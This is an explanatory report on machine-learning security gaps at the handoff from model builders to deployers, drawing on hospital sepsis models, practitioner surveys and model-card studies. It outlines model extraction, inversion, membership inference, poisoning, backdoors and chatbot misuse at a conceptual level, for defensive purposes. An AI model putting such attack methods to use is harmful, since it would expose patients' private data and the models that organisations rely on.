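# Security gaps between the builders and deployers of machine-learning models: theft, inversion and misuse

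## Who builds a model, who runs it, and what can go wrong

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from hand-written rules. Programmers write a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the training examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The builder is the person, team or company that trains the model, and the deployer puts it into service and runs it. The builder hands the model, or access to it, to the deployer. A security gap opens at this handoff when the builder knows of a weakness, or could find it with a test, but the deployer who would have to guard against it never hears of it.

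Many American hospitals run predictive models that other organizations built. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a government brief based on a national survey, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their electronic patient records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% used models from their records-software vendor, 52% used models from other outside firms, and 50% used models they built themselves. These shares overlap heavily, so the same hospital often builds some of the models it uses and gets others from outside.

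### One model, from training to the ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, offers hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

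*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) surveys published accounts of such projects and divides the work into data management, learning, verification and deployment, stages that overlap in practice. The sepsis model's builder and deployer shared the learning stage. Epic developed the model on data from three health systems and fixed its architecture (a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), its inputs, and its hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Staff at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston, then matched each input to its equivalent in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from early 2023 (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Epic therefore knows why it chose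 the design and how the design behaved at the first three sites, and makes the full details available to its customers, while the hospital group knows whose records shaped the final weights.

The group learned more about how the model performed locally by running it silently for almost six months in 2024. Every 15 minutes, the model gave each adult patient a score from 0 to 100, which the system stored but did not show to clinicians. A cutoff of 9 caught 82% of the encounters with sepsis, but only 11% of the encounters above the cutoff involved sepsis. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Another hospital could not simply use the same cutoff. When Wong and colleagues tested the model at four other health systems, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

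Epic did share some of what it knew about its model with customers. It had found in its own tests that scores were unstable during a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and it advised customers to disregard those scores. At the University of Michigan, following that advice left 30% of sepsis cases without a usable prediction before the illness set in. The warning was about accuracy rather than security, but a security warning would need the same elements: the weakness, the conditions under which it appears, and what the deployer should do. Builders can also share information informally. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting as the source for Epic's own accuracy figures.

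Before release, someone has to bundle the model's weights with the code that prepares inputs and returns results. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on this pipeline, describes an approval gate at this stage that combines automatic performance tests with manual review. The packaged model then usually sits behind an API, an interface through which other programs send it inputs and receive outputs without holding the model itself. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* describes this setup for a hospital's own model, which screens patients for opioid misuse. When a clinician opens a patient's chart, the records system calls Nebula, Epic's cloud platform. Nebula requests a score from the model, which runs on Databricks, a separate commercial platform, and the clinician sees an alert if the score passes a cutoff. The staff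 who keep the service running see requests, response times and outages. Neither the alert nor this operational data reveals what the model absorbed from its training data.

Since January 2025 a federal rule has required sellers of certified health records software to disclose to users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the tool's intended use, the uses it is unfit for, and descriptions of the training and test data. That duty ends on 28 December 2026. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recounts, the responsible office argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for other rules. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change, some on the grounds that the real readers were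 a hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams. That objection is a good one where security is concerned, because clinicians don't vet suppliers. Once the duty ends, a hospital that wants the information will have to require it in its contract.

### Four kinds of handoff

What a deployer can learn about a model on its own depends on its access. A deployer with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers, while one with white-box access can inspect the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's glossary and classification of attacks, reserves "white-box" for someone who also knows the training data and design, and uses "gray-box" for the range between black-box and white-box.

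Even black-box answers can carry more than a verdict. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a medical insurer's model that sorts applicants into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. The model computes a raw number z for each group and converts the numbers with a formula called softmax:

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)), and likewise for p₂ and p₃.

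The results are confidence scores, which are always positive and add up to 1. An applicant might score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three groups. An API can return all three scores or only the name of the highest-scoring group. Returning all three gives an attacker more information, though the deployer may see the choice as a matter of convenience.

| Handoff | What the deployer can see and change | What the builder can still observe |
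|---|---|---|
| Between two teams in one company | Potentially everything, including weights, training code and test results; can ask for retraining | Live use, if the operating team shares its logs |
| A customer using the builder's API | Inputs and outputs; can change what it sends, who may send it, and what happens to the answers | Every query from the customer's account, but seldom the person behind it |
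| A cloud host or reseller in between | Inputs, outputs and whatever settings the host offers | What the host agrees to pass on |
| A downloaded model file | The weights; can retrain the model or strip out its safeguards | Nothing, unless the deployer reports back |

A model's builders and deployers may not share what they know, even when they have the same employer. *DEPLOYR* describes an arrangement at Stanford in which the medical school operates the research infrastructure and the hospital's clinical side operates its own. Researchers develop a model on records stripped of names, then expose it as an API that the live records system calls. The two sides work with different data and for different purposes, and Paleyes and colleagues list "mixed team dynamics" among the persistent difficulties of deployment.

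A customer that uses a model through an API cannot inspect the model, but the builder can watch for suspicious patterns across all its customers and can repair or withdraw the model centrally. The builder generally cannot tell whether 10,000 queries from one customer's account come from 10,000 patients or from one person with a script. The customer may know, because it runs the login page.

When a host runs the model between builder and customer, each party sees less of the whole system. The host can see traffic from many customers but may know little about how the builder trained the model or what any customer uses it for. Hosts also add their own security weaknesses. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites work by IBM's X-Force security team showing that an intruder with valid credentials could steal models and training data from widely used commercial platforms, including Microsoft's Azure Machine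 Learning and Google's Vertex AI.

Unlike an API customer, a deployer that downloads the model file can run any test it has the skill for, but the builder cannot see an attack or recall the file. Real arrangements also mix these types. A hospital that uses Epic's sepsis model gets it from Epic and runs it inside Epic's software, but the hospital does the final round of training, which makes it a builder too.

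### Theft, inversion, membership inference and misuse

Model theft covers two different acts. An employee can steal the weights file, or a customer can send a risk model data for thousands of invented patients, record the scores, and train an imitation on them. The second act is called model extraction.

Model inversion targets a person or a group of people. Suppose an insurer knows a patient's age, medication and hospital risk score, but not the diagnosis. It could submit one version of the record to the model for each possible diagnosis and see which produces the known score.

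Membership inference is a narrower attack, used to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. That information alone can be damaging. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, an employer who establishes that a job applicant's record was in the training data learns that the applicant has HIV.

An attacker can misuse a model without learning anything secret. For example, a fraudster can open the chat assistant on a hospital's website and have it write convincing demands for payment in the hospital's name. The assistant is working normally, but the fraudster is using it for a purpose the hospital forbids.

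Security engineers traditionally sort harms under confidentiality (secrets stay with those entitled to them), integrity (the system produces the results it should) and availability (it works when people need it). Theft, inversion and membership inference all breach confidentiality, but theft exposes the model, while the other two expose information about the people in the data. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers on attacks against machine learning tend to use "privacy" for both kinds of breach, which can mislead a reader who expects the word to refer to people.

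Misuse does not fit well under the old headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability, since the payment demands leave the model secret, accurate and online. Vassilev and colleagues give misuse its own category, but only for generative AI, which produces text or images. In attacks on integrity, small changes to a stop sign have made image classifiers read it as a speed limit. In attacks on availability, specially designed queries can make a model use so much time or energy that other users have to wait. This matters to a service like the opioid screener, whose developers aimed for less than nine hours of downtime a year. One kind of breach can also make another easier. Papernot explains that a thief can search a stolen copy at leisure for inputs that fool it, and many of those inputs will also fool the original.

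### Why ordinary software security does not cover this

If a programmer forgets to make an API check passwords, the API has a bug, because the code doesn't do what its author intended. Someone can find and correct the faulty line and send the same patch to every customer, and a scanner can then look for machines still running the old version.

A model can learn a weakness in training even when its code has no errors. Suppose an HIV clinic's model gives more confident answers about patients it was trained on than about other people. Every instruction in the program works as intended, but the weights produce this difference because training rewarded a close fit to those patients.

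The attacker may do nothing that a security system would treat as an intrusion. The employer in the example needs only a working login and a correctly formatted record. The query is encrypted in transit, passes the access check, and appears in the log as a normal request. A large campaign to copy a model may stand out by its number of queries, but a query about one person may not. Malware scanners do not detect the attack because it contains no hostile code.

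Most training methods assume that the inputs a model receives in use will resemble its training data, and Papernot attributes much of the problem to this assumption. If the insurer's model receives the records of an applicant whose only condition is short-sightedness, softmax will still give cancer, diabetes and low risk scores that add up to 1, because the model has no way to answer "none of these". Such inputs can occur by accident, but an attacker looks for them deliberately.

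Repair is also harder. A deployer can withhold answers when confidence is low, but Papernot regards this as a way to make attacks harder, not a cure, since an attacker can adapt to the threshold. Modern cryptography often relies on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and most defences are supported only by experiments. A defence that works now may fail against a later attack, so a deployer needs the builder to keep it informed long after the handoff.

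Because each hospital group trains the model on its own records, the model's tendency to reveal patients' data could differ from one group to the next. Someone would have to measure it separately for each resulting model, whereas one patch would fix a coding error in every copy of the same version of Epic's software. Epic knows the design best, but the hospital has the records needed to test for leaks of patients' data.

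Ordinary security is still necessary. Papernot's rule is that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it, and a leaked model file turns black-box access into white-box access. But a hospital can patch its servers, encrypt its traffic and control its passwords and still know nothing about what information its models leak.

Hospitals mostly check their predictive models for accuracy and bias rather than security. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using such models in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Their brief gives no figure for tests of security or privacy leaks. When asked who was accountable for evaluating the models, 41% of hospitals named their IT staff, the lowest share for any group.

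## Why people who deploy models know little about their weaknesses

Like hospitals, many other organizations test their models for accuracy but neglect security. Since 2020, several research groups have asked practitioners in many industries how they protect machine-learning models from attack, and most of those practitioners did little or nothing. Some had never heard of such attacks. Others assumed that a supplier or another team was handling the problem, or doubted that anyone would attack them.

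For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and six colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who in a small firm could be the same person. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, government and banking, where one would expect above-average caution. All 28 said the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and how to defend against them. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

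Kumar and colleagues' main result is that just under 90% of the organisations they studied lack the right tools to secure their models. Their introduction puts the figure at 25 of 28. Their findings put it at 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. Counting those three as lacking tools would account for the difference, but the paper does not explain it.

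The interviewers also went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organisation which one would hurt it most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies the model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Infers private data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on cue | 4 |
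| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it | 2 |
| Five others | Includes attacks through a supplier | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the counts are approximate. No organisation chose a malicious provider who recovers the customer's training data, or an attack on the supply chain, although ten of them relied on machine-learning services bought from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This suggests that buyers did not see their suppliers as the main source of danger, though some may still have worried about them, since each organisation could name only one attack.

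### Whose job it is

Many of the security analysts in these interviews expected the supplier to provide protection. They assumed that the algorithms in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, free toolkits for building models, had already withstood attack, because large companies usually test the software libraries they publish. One organisation that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". That is a reasonable expectation for the provider's code and servers, but not for model weights trained on the customer's own records.

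Inside companies, too, people leave the defense of models to someone else. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who build models or prepare the data for them. They recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Hardly anyone could say who was responsible for defending a model. One engineer called it the security programmer's job, one data scientist would have left a resulting bug to the web developers, and a software engineer thought the company's owner would answer for a breach. Only one participant reported a dedicated team.

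The security teams that people assigned the job to often had no contact with the machine-learning staff. A data scientist and manager who worked on banking models described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never shared a project with it. Kumar and colleagues heard from the security side that analysts could not see how their organisations' models were operating. The people who handled different stages of the same model were also cut off from one another. Data scientists did not know how colleagues had gathered the data, and a data engineer did not know what the model would need. This matters for poisoning in particular, because an attacker corrupts the data at the start and the wrong answers appear only once the model is in service. Whoever notices the wrong answers may have no contact with the person who could find the cause.

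The same attitude turns up in small firms, so separate departments cannot fully explain it. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) held 15 interviews at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals had declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Each participant was asked to draw a machine-learning project and mark where an attacker might get in. Four of the 15 placed responsibility for attacks on the model elsewhere, such as with the client or "the other teams". No participant did this with ordinary threats such as stolen passwords, which they assumed were their own concern.

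The money and time needed to defend models also discourage people from doing it. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study who worked for a military contractor said adequate expertise would require three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One analyst thought a bank would refuse to lose money through lower accuracy, so its security staff would have to adapt rather than its modellers. When the interviewers asked how they would protect a model, many participants said they would look for a ready-made package or a setting in their cloud service, but none of them knew of one.

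### What practitioners learn and what they test

Nearly half of Mink and colleagues' participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Mink and colleagues sort the obstacles into three groups: people seldom come across the subject, they cannot assess their own risk, and their organisations give them little reason or support to act. The last group includes unclear ownership and isolated teams.

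Practitioners in a fast-moving field rarely hear about attacks on models because they learn what a project, a compliance course or a degree requires, and almost none of these covers the subject. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. No participant had come across attacks on models in an online course. Three had come across them at university and could name at least one threat, but none of the three could describe a defence. Many participants knew that sensitive data needs protection but did not apply this to the model trained on it. One data scientist working on financial forecasts said the data should not leak but did not think there was "anything specific to models" to worry about.

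Even people who know of the attacks can misjudge who is able to carry them out. An attacker can often craft misleading inputs from outside a company by sending queries to its model. One engineer, whose company offered its models to clients through an API, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to do this. The banking data scientist's clients could also submit inputs and receive predictions, in their case from models trained on sensitive financial data. A dishonest client with a valid account would already be past the security team, but the data scientist felt covered because that team was the first line of defence.

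Participants tested their models mostly for accuracy or for how they handled odd inputs, such as negative numbers and very long sentences. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it is unlikely to reveal a leak of training data, because such a leak does not look like a failure. One participant had tested a model for deliberate attacks before release, and nobody watched for them afterwards.

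Bieringer and colleagues found similar confusion among better-qualified people. Nine of the 14 participants who filled in the background questionnaire had doctorates, and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. When asked about misleading inputs, a participant at a health-care company talked about how the model was deployed and then about which access keys the company used. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software module, when the interviewers meant a trigger hidden in a neural network. Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned some defence, and all thirteen named ordinary security measures such as encryption or passwords. Eight also mentioned measures that make a model harder to attack, including human checks on its output and regular retraining, but they had often introduced these for other reasons. Such a company could drop the human check to save money without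 realising it had removed a defence.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. The 40 who said they knew about adversarial machine learning rated such attacks as more relevant to their work than the other 99 did, and their organisations had more protective measures in place. This suggests that informing staff could help, but the result is hard to interpret because the measures included general ones such as documentation and incident response plans, respondents assessed their own knowledge, and worry may have led people to study the subject. Handling sensitive data did not seem to be enough on its own to raise concern. The 18 respondents in health care were no more worried about membership inference than everyone else, though with so few people the survey could have missed a real difference.

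Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report that a background in security went with concern about these attacks and a background in machine learning did not, but their evidence is weak. The finding would matter for the handoff, because it would mean that builders' expertise does not alert them to the danger. The survey had only 12 respondents, recruited partly at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Ten of them had worked in machine learning, which leaves two people for comparison. Kakkad and colleagues ran six tests and treated any p-value below 0.05 as a correlation. (A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance if there were no real relationship.) The p-value was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning, which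 is hardly a difference. The usual correction for six tests lowers the threshold to about 0.008, and neither security result meets it. Grosse and colleagues' larger survey also partly contradicts the finding, since respondents with more knowledge of machine learning were more concerned about two of the attacks, membership inference and misleading inputs.

### What teams ask of each other

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. These interviews are the most directly relevant to the handoff, although they were not about security. The paper distinguishes a model team, which trains the model, from a product team, which builds the software around it. In 13 organisations the model came first and the product was built around it, in another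 13 the team added a model to a planned or existing product, and in two the work ran in parallel.

Whatever the order, the product team's requirements rarely went beyond accuracy and the security and privacy of data. Few participants had received limits on response time or memory, and two had received requirements about fairness. The data requirements usually came from the law or from whoever owned the data. These requirements can govern how the model team stores and uses records without covering what the finished model reveals about them. If nobody asks the builders to test the model for leaks, they have little reason to do it, and without a test they have no results to give the deployers.

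One of the organisations made an internal product to control quality in a production process. It gave confidential data to another company, whose four data scientists trained the model, deployed it and supplied an API. The relationship was distant and formal. The outside company knew how it had trained the model, while the customer knew how much damage a leak of the data would do. Anyone judging whether the API was safe to open to more users would need to know both.

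Another organisation, a team of eight, built health software for a government client and received feedback only when something went wrong. Such feedback can alert the team to crashes and bad predictions, but it would not alert them to membership inference, which doesn't disrupt the software.

Builders also lack information that deployers have. Model teams told Nahar and colleagues that they often received a dataset and a goal with little explanation of the product, and had to guess the intentions behind them. One participant's team couldn't decide which data was relevant because it didn't know the model's intended domain. A team that doesn't know where its model will run can't know whether strangers will be able to query it, and any warning it wrote would have to be very general. Most organisations gathered requirements informally and seldom documented them well. Nahar and colleagues suggest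 starting from existing templates such as model cards, which are short standard documents that describe a model.

These difficulties have persisted. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which tension and poor communication between the two groups delayed production. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), which concerns the semiconductor industry, cites a recurring knowledge mismatch that forces experienced data scientists to translate their work for colleagues outside the field. Managers notice delays and have a reason to fix them, but they may not notice that a security warning was never passed on, because its absence doesn't delay production.

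### How far the evidence reaches deployers

Most of these people were not deployers in the strict sense. Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff, and Mink and colleagues required experience in developing models or gathering data for them. Nahar and colleagues interviewed no clients; of their 45 participants, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and two in operations, keeping systems running. The claim that deployers know little about their models' weaknesses is therefore partly an inference. If builders have rarely heard of an attack, they cannot have told deployers much about it. Deployers might learn of it elsewhere, for example from their own security staff, but the security staff Kumar and colleagues interviewed mostly could not detect or respond to such attacks.

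A later survey is more relevant to people who use other companies' models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, though 70 of them completed only part of the questionnaire. It found that 48.1% took models from third parties and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on their own data. About a quarter used no third-party models. So it is common in other industries too for deployers to do part of the training, as the hospital group does with Epic's sepsis model, and a weakness in a downloaded model can end up in many products.

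In the same survey, about a third of respondents let outsiders submit queries and see the results but kept the training data and weights closed. A quarter gave outsiders no access. Where outsiders could send queries, the limits tended to be either very low or absent. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. Most published methods for copying a model need between 100 and 100,000 queries, so a low limit would stop many of them.

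Respondents who knew more about AI security did not set tighter limits or give less access. The researchers tested 56 relationships and used a very strict threshold to avoid false positives, so they could have missed a modest effect. They suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may determine access. This complicates the hopeful finding from the survey of 139, because an engineer may understand the risk and still have no say in whether the company sells unlimited queries.

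Grosse and colleagues did not send the later questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. That was reasonable for a study of people who work directly on models, but it excluded deployers who train nothing and build a product on someone else's API. These deployers depend on the builder more than any group in these studies does, and many more companies work this way now than in 2023.

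### When neglect may be reasonable

Some practitioners had good reasons for ignoring particular attacks. In the survey of 139, respondents who dismissed membership inference often said their training data was public or not sensitive. Some who dismissed model stealing offered no API, or replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worth little. These judgements depend on how a company uses its model, so an outside builder could not have made them.

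*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly that real attackers differ from those imagined in much academic work, who calculate a gradient. A gradient shows how to adjust each part of an input to change the model's answer fastest, and calculating it exactly requires the model's weights. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident that involved a gradient calculation. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to review. The vast majority resembled nothing in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

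They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. They argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, so defenders should spend their money on the most likely threats. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders can neither inspect nor query freely.

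This is a strong case against buying expensive defences against gradient attacks, but a weaker one for not knowing how a model can fail, since the old tricks still caused problems for a modern detector. The incident database is also likely to miss attacks that nobody notices, and none of Mink and colleagues' participants was looking for attacks. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

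Attacks on models do happen. Of the 139 people surveyed, 24 had seen someone get round an AI system. Five of their descriptions concerned the model itself, though two of those, about self-driving cars, may have been accidents. The most detailed came from a company whose partner's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. Mink and colleagues cite criminals who fooled the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that attacks are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, and that even those who know the risks struggle to evaluate their own systems.

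Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the case for neglect into arithmetic. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, trained to resist misleading inputs but less accurate in normal use. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs equally often on attacks and on normal inputs. The two models then cost the same when

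cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error do equal harm, this reduces to z = Ap. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. This threshold doesn't account for training, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for the robust model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one.

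The result depends heavily on assuming that a successful attack and an ordinary error cost the same. If an attack costs ten times as much, the break-even accuracy from the same equation is about 86%, and a robust model looks much more attractive. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in cost can be even larger. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not if a fraudster has already moved the money to an uncooperative country.

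The calculation also needs figures from both the builder and the deployer. The builder is best placed to measure how much a defence would reduce accuracy. The deployer knows what a successful attack would cost its business and is better able to estimate how often attacks occur. A company that has none of these figures may still be right to do nothing, but only by luck.

The equation covers only misleading inputs, so theft and privacy leaks need separate treatment. Raff and colleagues consider model theft generally unrealistic, because building a model would be easier and a thief who stole one instead would always lag behind the victim. That view is hard to reconcile with the distillation campaigns against American AI companies, in which outsiders trained their own models on the companies' outputs. For leaks of personal data, Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a method that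 adds carefully measured randomness so that no single record has much effect on the results. They consider the problem solvable this way, with some loss of accuracy. But someone has to ask for the method, and several participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had not known that a model could leak data.

A deployer can take many of the cheaper measures that Raff and colleagues propose, such as requiring a credit card before granting access, returning only "match" or "no match", and having experts check a random sample of predictions. Raff and colleagues consider robust training worthwhile mainly where attackers may already have stolen the model or its data, or where customers receive the model and can take it apart. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus product with a machine-learning detector. Researchers worked out from the product which files it treated as safe, then got malware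 past it by adding pieces of text associated with those files.

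## The 2020 proposal for automatic checks at the handoff

A deployer can choose sensible defences only if it knows how its model can fail. Gupta and Galinkin (2020) proposed in *Green Lighting ML*, a short workshop paper from July of that year, that builders supply this knowledge through automatic tests instead of relying on written documents. Abhishek Gupta worked at Microsoft and Erick Galinkin at the security company Rapid7, and both belonged to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They were concerned that the engineers who put a model into service often know few of its details, and so may never consider theft, inversion or misuse.

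### From documents to green lights

By 2020 builders already had several templates for describing a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, introduced the model card in 2019. It has nine sections: the model's basic details, its intended use, factors that affect its performance (such as demographic group), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations, and caveats. At about the same time, Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed factsheets, which describe a whole AI service. They are based on the declarations suppliers in other industries issue to state that a product meets a standard. Arnold's group wanted factsheets to cover security, but the model card, which became the more popular format, has no section for it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* points out that the closest is the section on ethical considerations,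 which covers risks and harms in general.

Gupta and Galinkin observe that few builders were using these templates, and they suspect that the work is too laborious. People have to write the documents by hand, the documents follow no common standard, and readers get little practical value from them. Gupta and Galinkin also argue that builders won't write documentation for its own sake, especially if nobody enforces it. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and for the low value of documentation they cite a 2001 paper about ordinary software.

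The proposed alternative comes from the way programmers release software. On a large project, many people change the same code, and any change can break something. Under continuous integration, a server rebuilds the program and runs a set of small tests every time a programmer submits a change. One test might give a hospital's risk calculator a patient aged −5 and check that the program rejects the record. If all the tests pass, the server marks the change green, and another automatic step, continuous deployment, can send it to a trial system and then to users. If a test fails, the server marks the change red and it normally goes no further. Many public projects display the latest result as a status badge, a small coloured label on the project's web page with words such as "build passing".

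According to Gupta and Galinkin, software teams look for "blue lights and green boxes" when they decide whether to trust a product, because reading documentation takes more time and effort. They predict that people who deploy models would do the same. They therefore want to put security and ethics checks into tools that builders already use, such as MLflow, which tracks training runs and model versions. The results would help a team decide whether to build a defence into the model or into the software around it. They also call for a risk score, based on shared definitions, so that people can compare systems.

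For the hospital group's sepsis model, such a pipeline might attempt membership inference after each round of training and stop the release if the attack succeeded too often. The engineers installing the model would not need to know how the attack works. This matters because infrastructure engineers, Gupta and Galinkin note, concentrate on keeping a service available and able to handle more users. The pair add that most model APIs check little about an input beyond whether it has the right dimensions.

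### How completely builders fill in model cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had cards, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Using keywords to detect sections, the researchers found that about 74% of the cards described training, 17% limitations and 15% evaluation. Cards for the 100 most-downloaded models did better, with 39% describing limitations. Security was not a main theme of the limitations sections, which mainly covered disclaimers, flaws in the data, and flaws in the model such as bias or a maximum input length.

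The figures for less prominent models seem to have changed little since then. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Its software found documented technical limitations for 17% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. The two studies used different samples and methods. The software may also have missed some information, since it found no statement of intended use for any model.

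In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Three quarters of the cards included safety-specific fields, and 288 contained at least one keyword related to information security. Gupta and Galinkin's complaint about low adoption is out of date for these models, but their complaint about practical value still holds. The safety sections often give only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the builder tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards fail. A hospital could not use such a warning to decide whether to limit queries.

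Chae and colleagues also found that the number of downloads barely predicted how thorough a card was, while the identity of the developer was a much better predictor. They compared popular models only with one another, so this need not conflict with Liang and colleagues' result for the top 100, or with an earlier study, cited in *Learning From the Best* (2026), in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better cards than the bottom 1,000. A deployer can expect a popular model to have a better card than an obscure one, but can't use popularity to judge which of two popular models has the better card.

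Counting filled-in sections can also exaggerate how much builders disclose. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the text was copied from a set of 2,672 cards. Some copying makes sense when one model is a slightly altered version of another, but further training can change what a model leaks, and copied text will not reflect that.

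The evidence that labour is the main obstacle is mixed. The best support comes from the section on environmental impact. Only 639 of the cards that Liang and colleagues studied had one, and model-building tools had written 542 of those automatically, so most of the builders who reported their emissions did so because software did it for them. But Liang's team also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and this took an average of only 40 minutes per card, a small effort compared with training a model. Perhaps builders see too little reward in it. The team added the new cards in two batches. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the smaller batch, with no significant change in a comparison group. For the 26 in the larger batch, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, though the researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving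 holiday may have hidden an effect.

Forty minutes is also enough only if the author already has results to put in a security section. Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had never tested a model against an attack, so they would have had none. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes adding a tenth section to the model card, covering such things as query limits, defences against theft and the results of security tests, but acknowledges that the person writing the card may not have this information. Rao and colleagues built a tool that drafts a risk section from existing cards and reports of real incidents. In a trial with 50 developers, 74% preferred its reports to an ordinary card. Such a tool saves labour, but it can't discover that a particular model leaks patients' records, as automatic testing could. Gupta and Galinkin's proposal is therefore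 more useful than their own argument about paperwork suggests.

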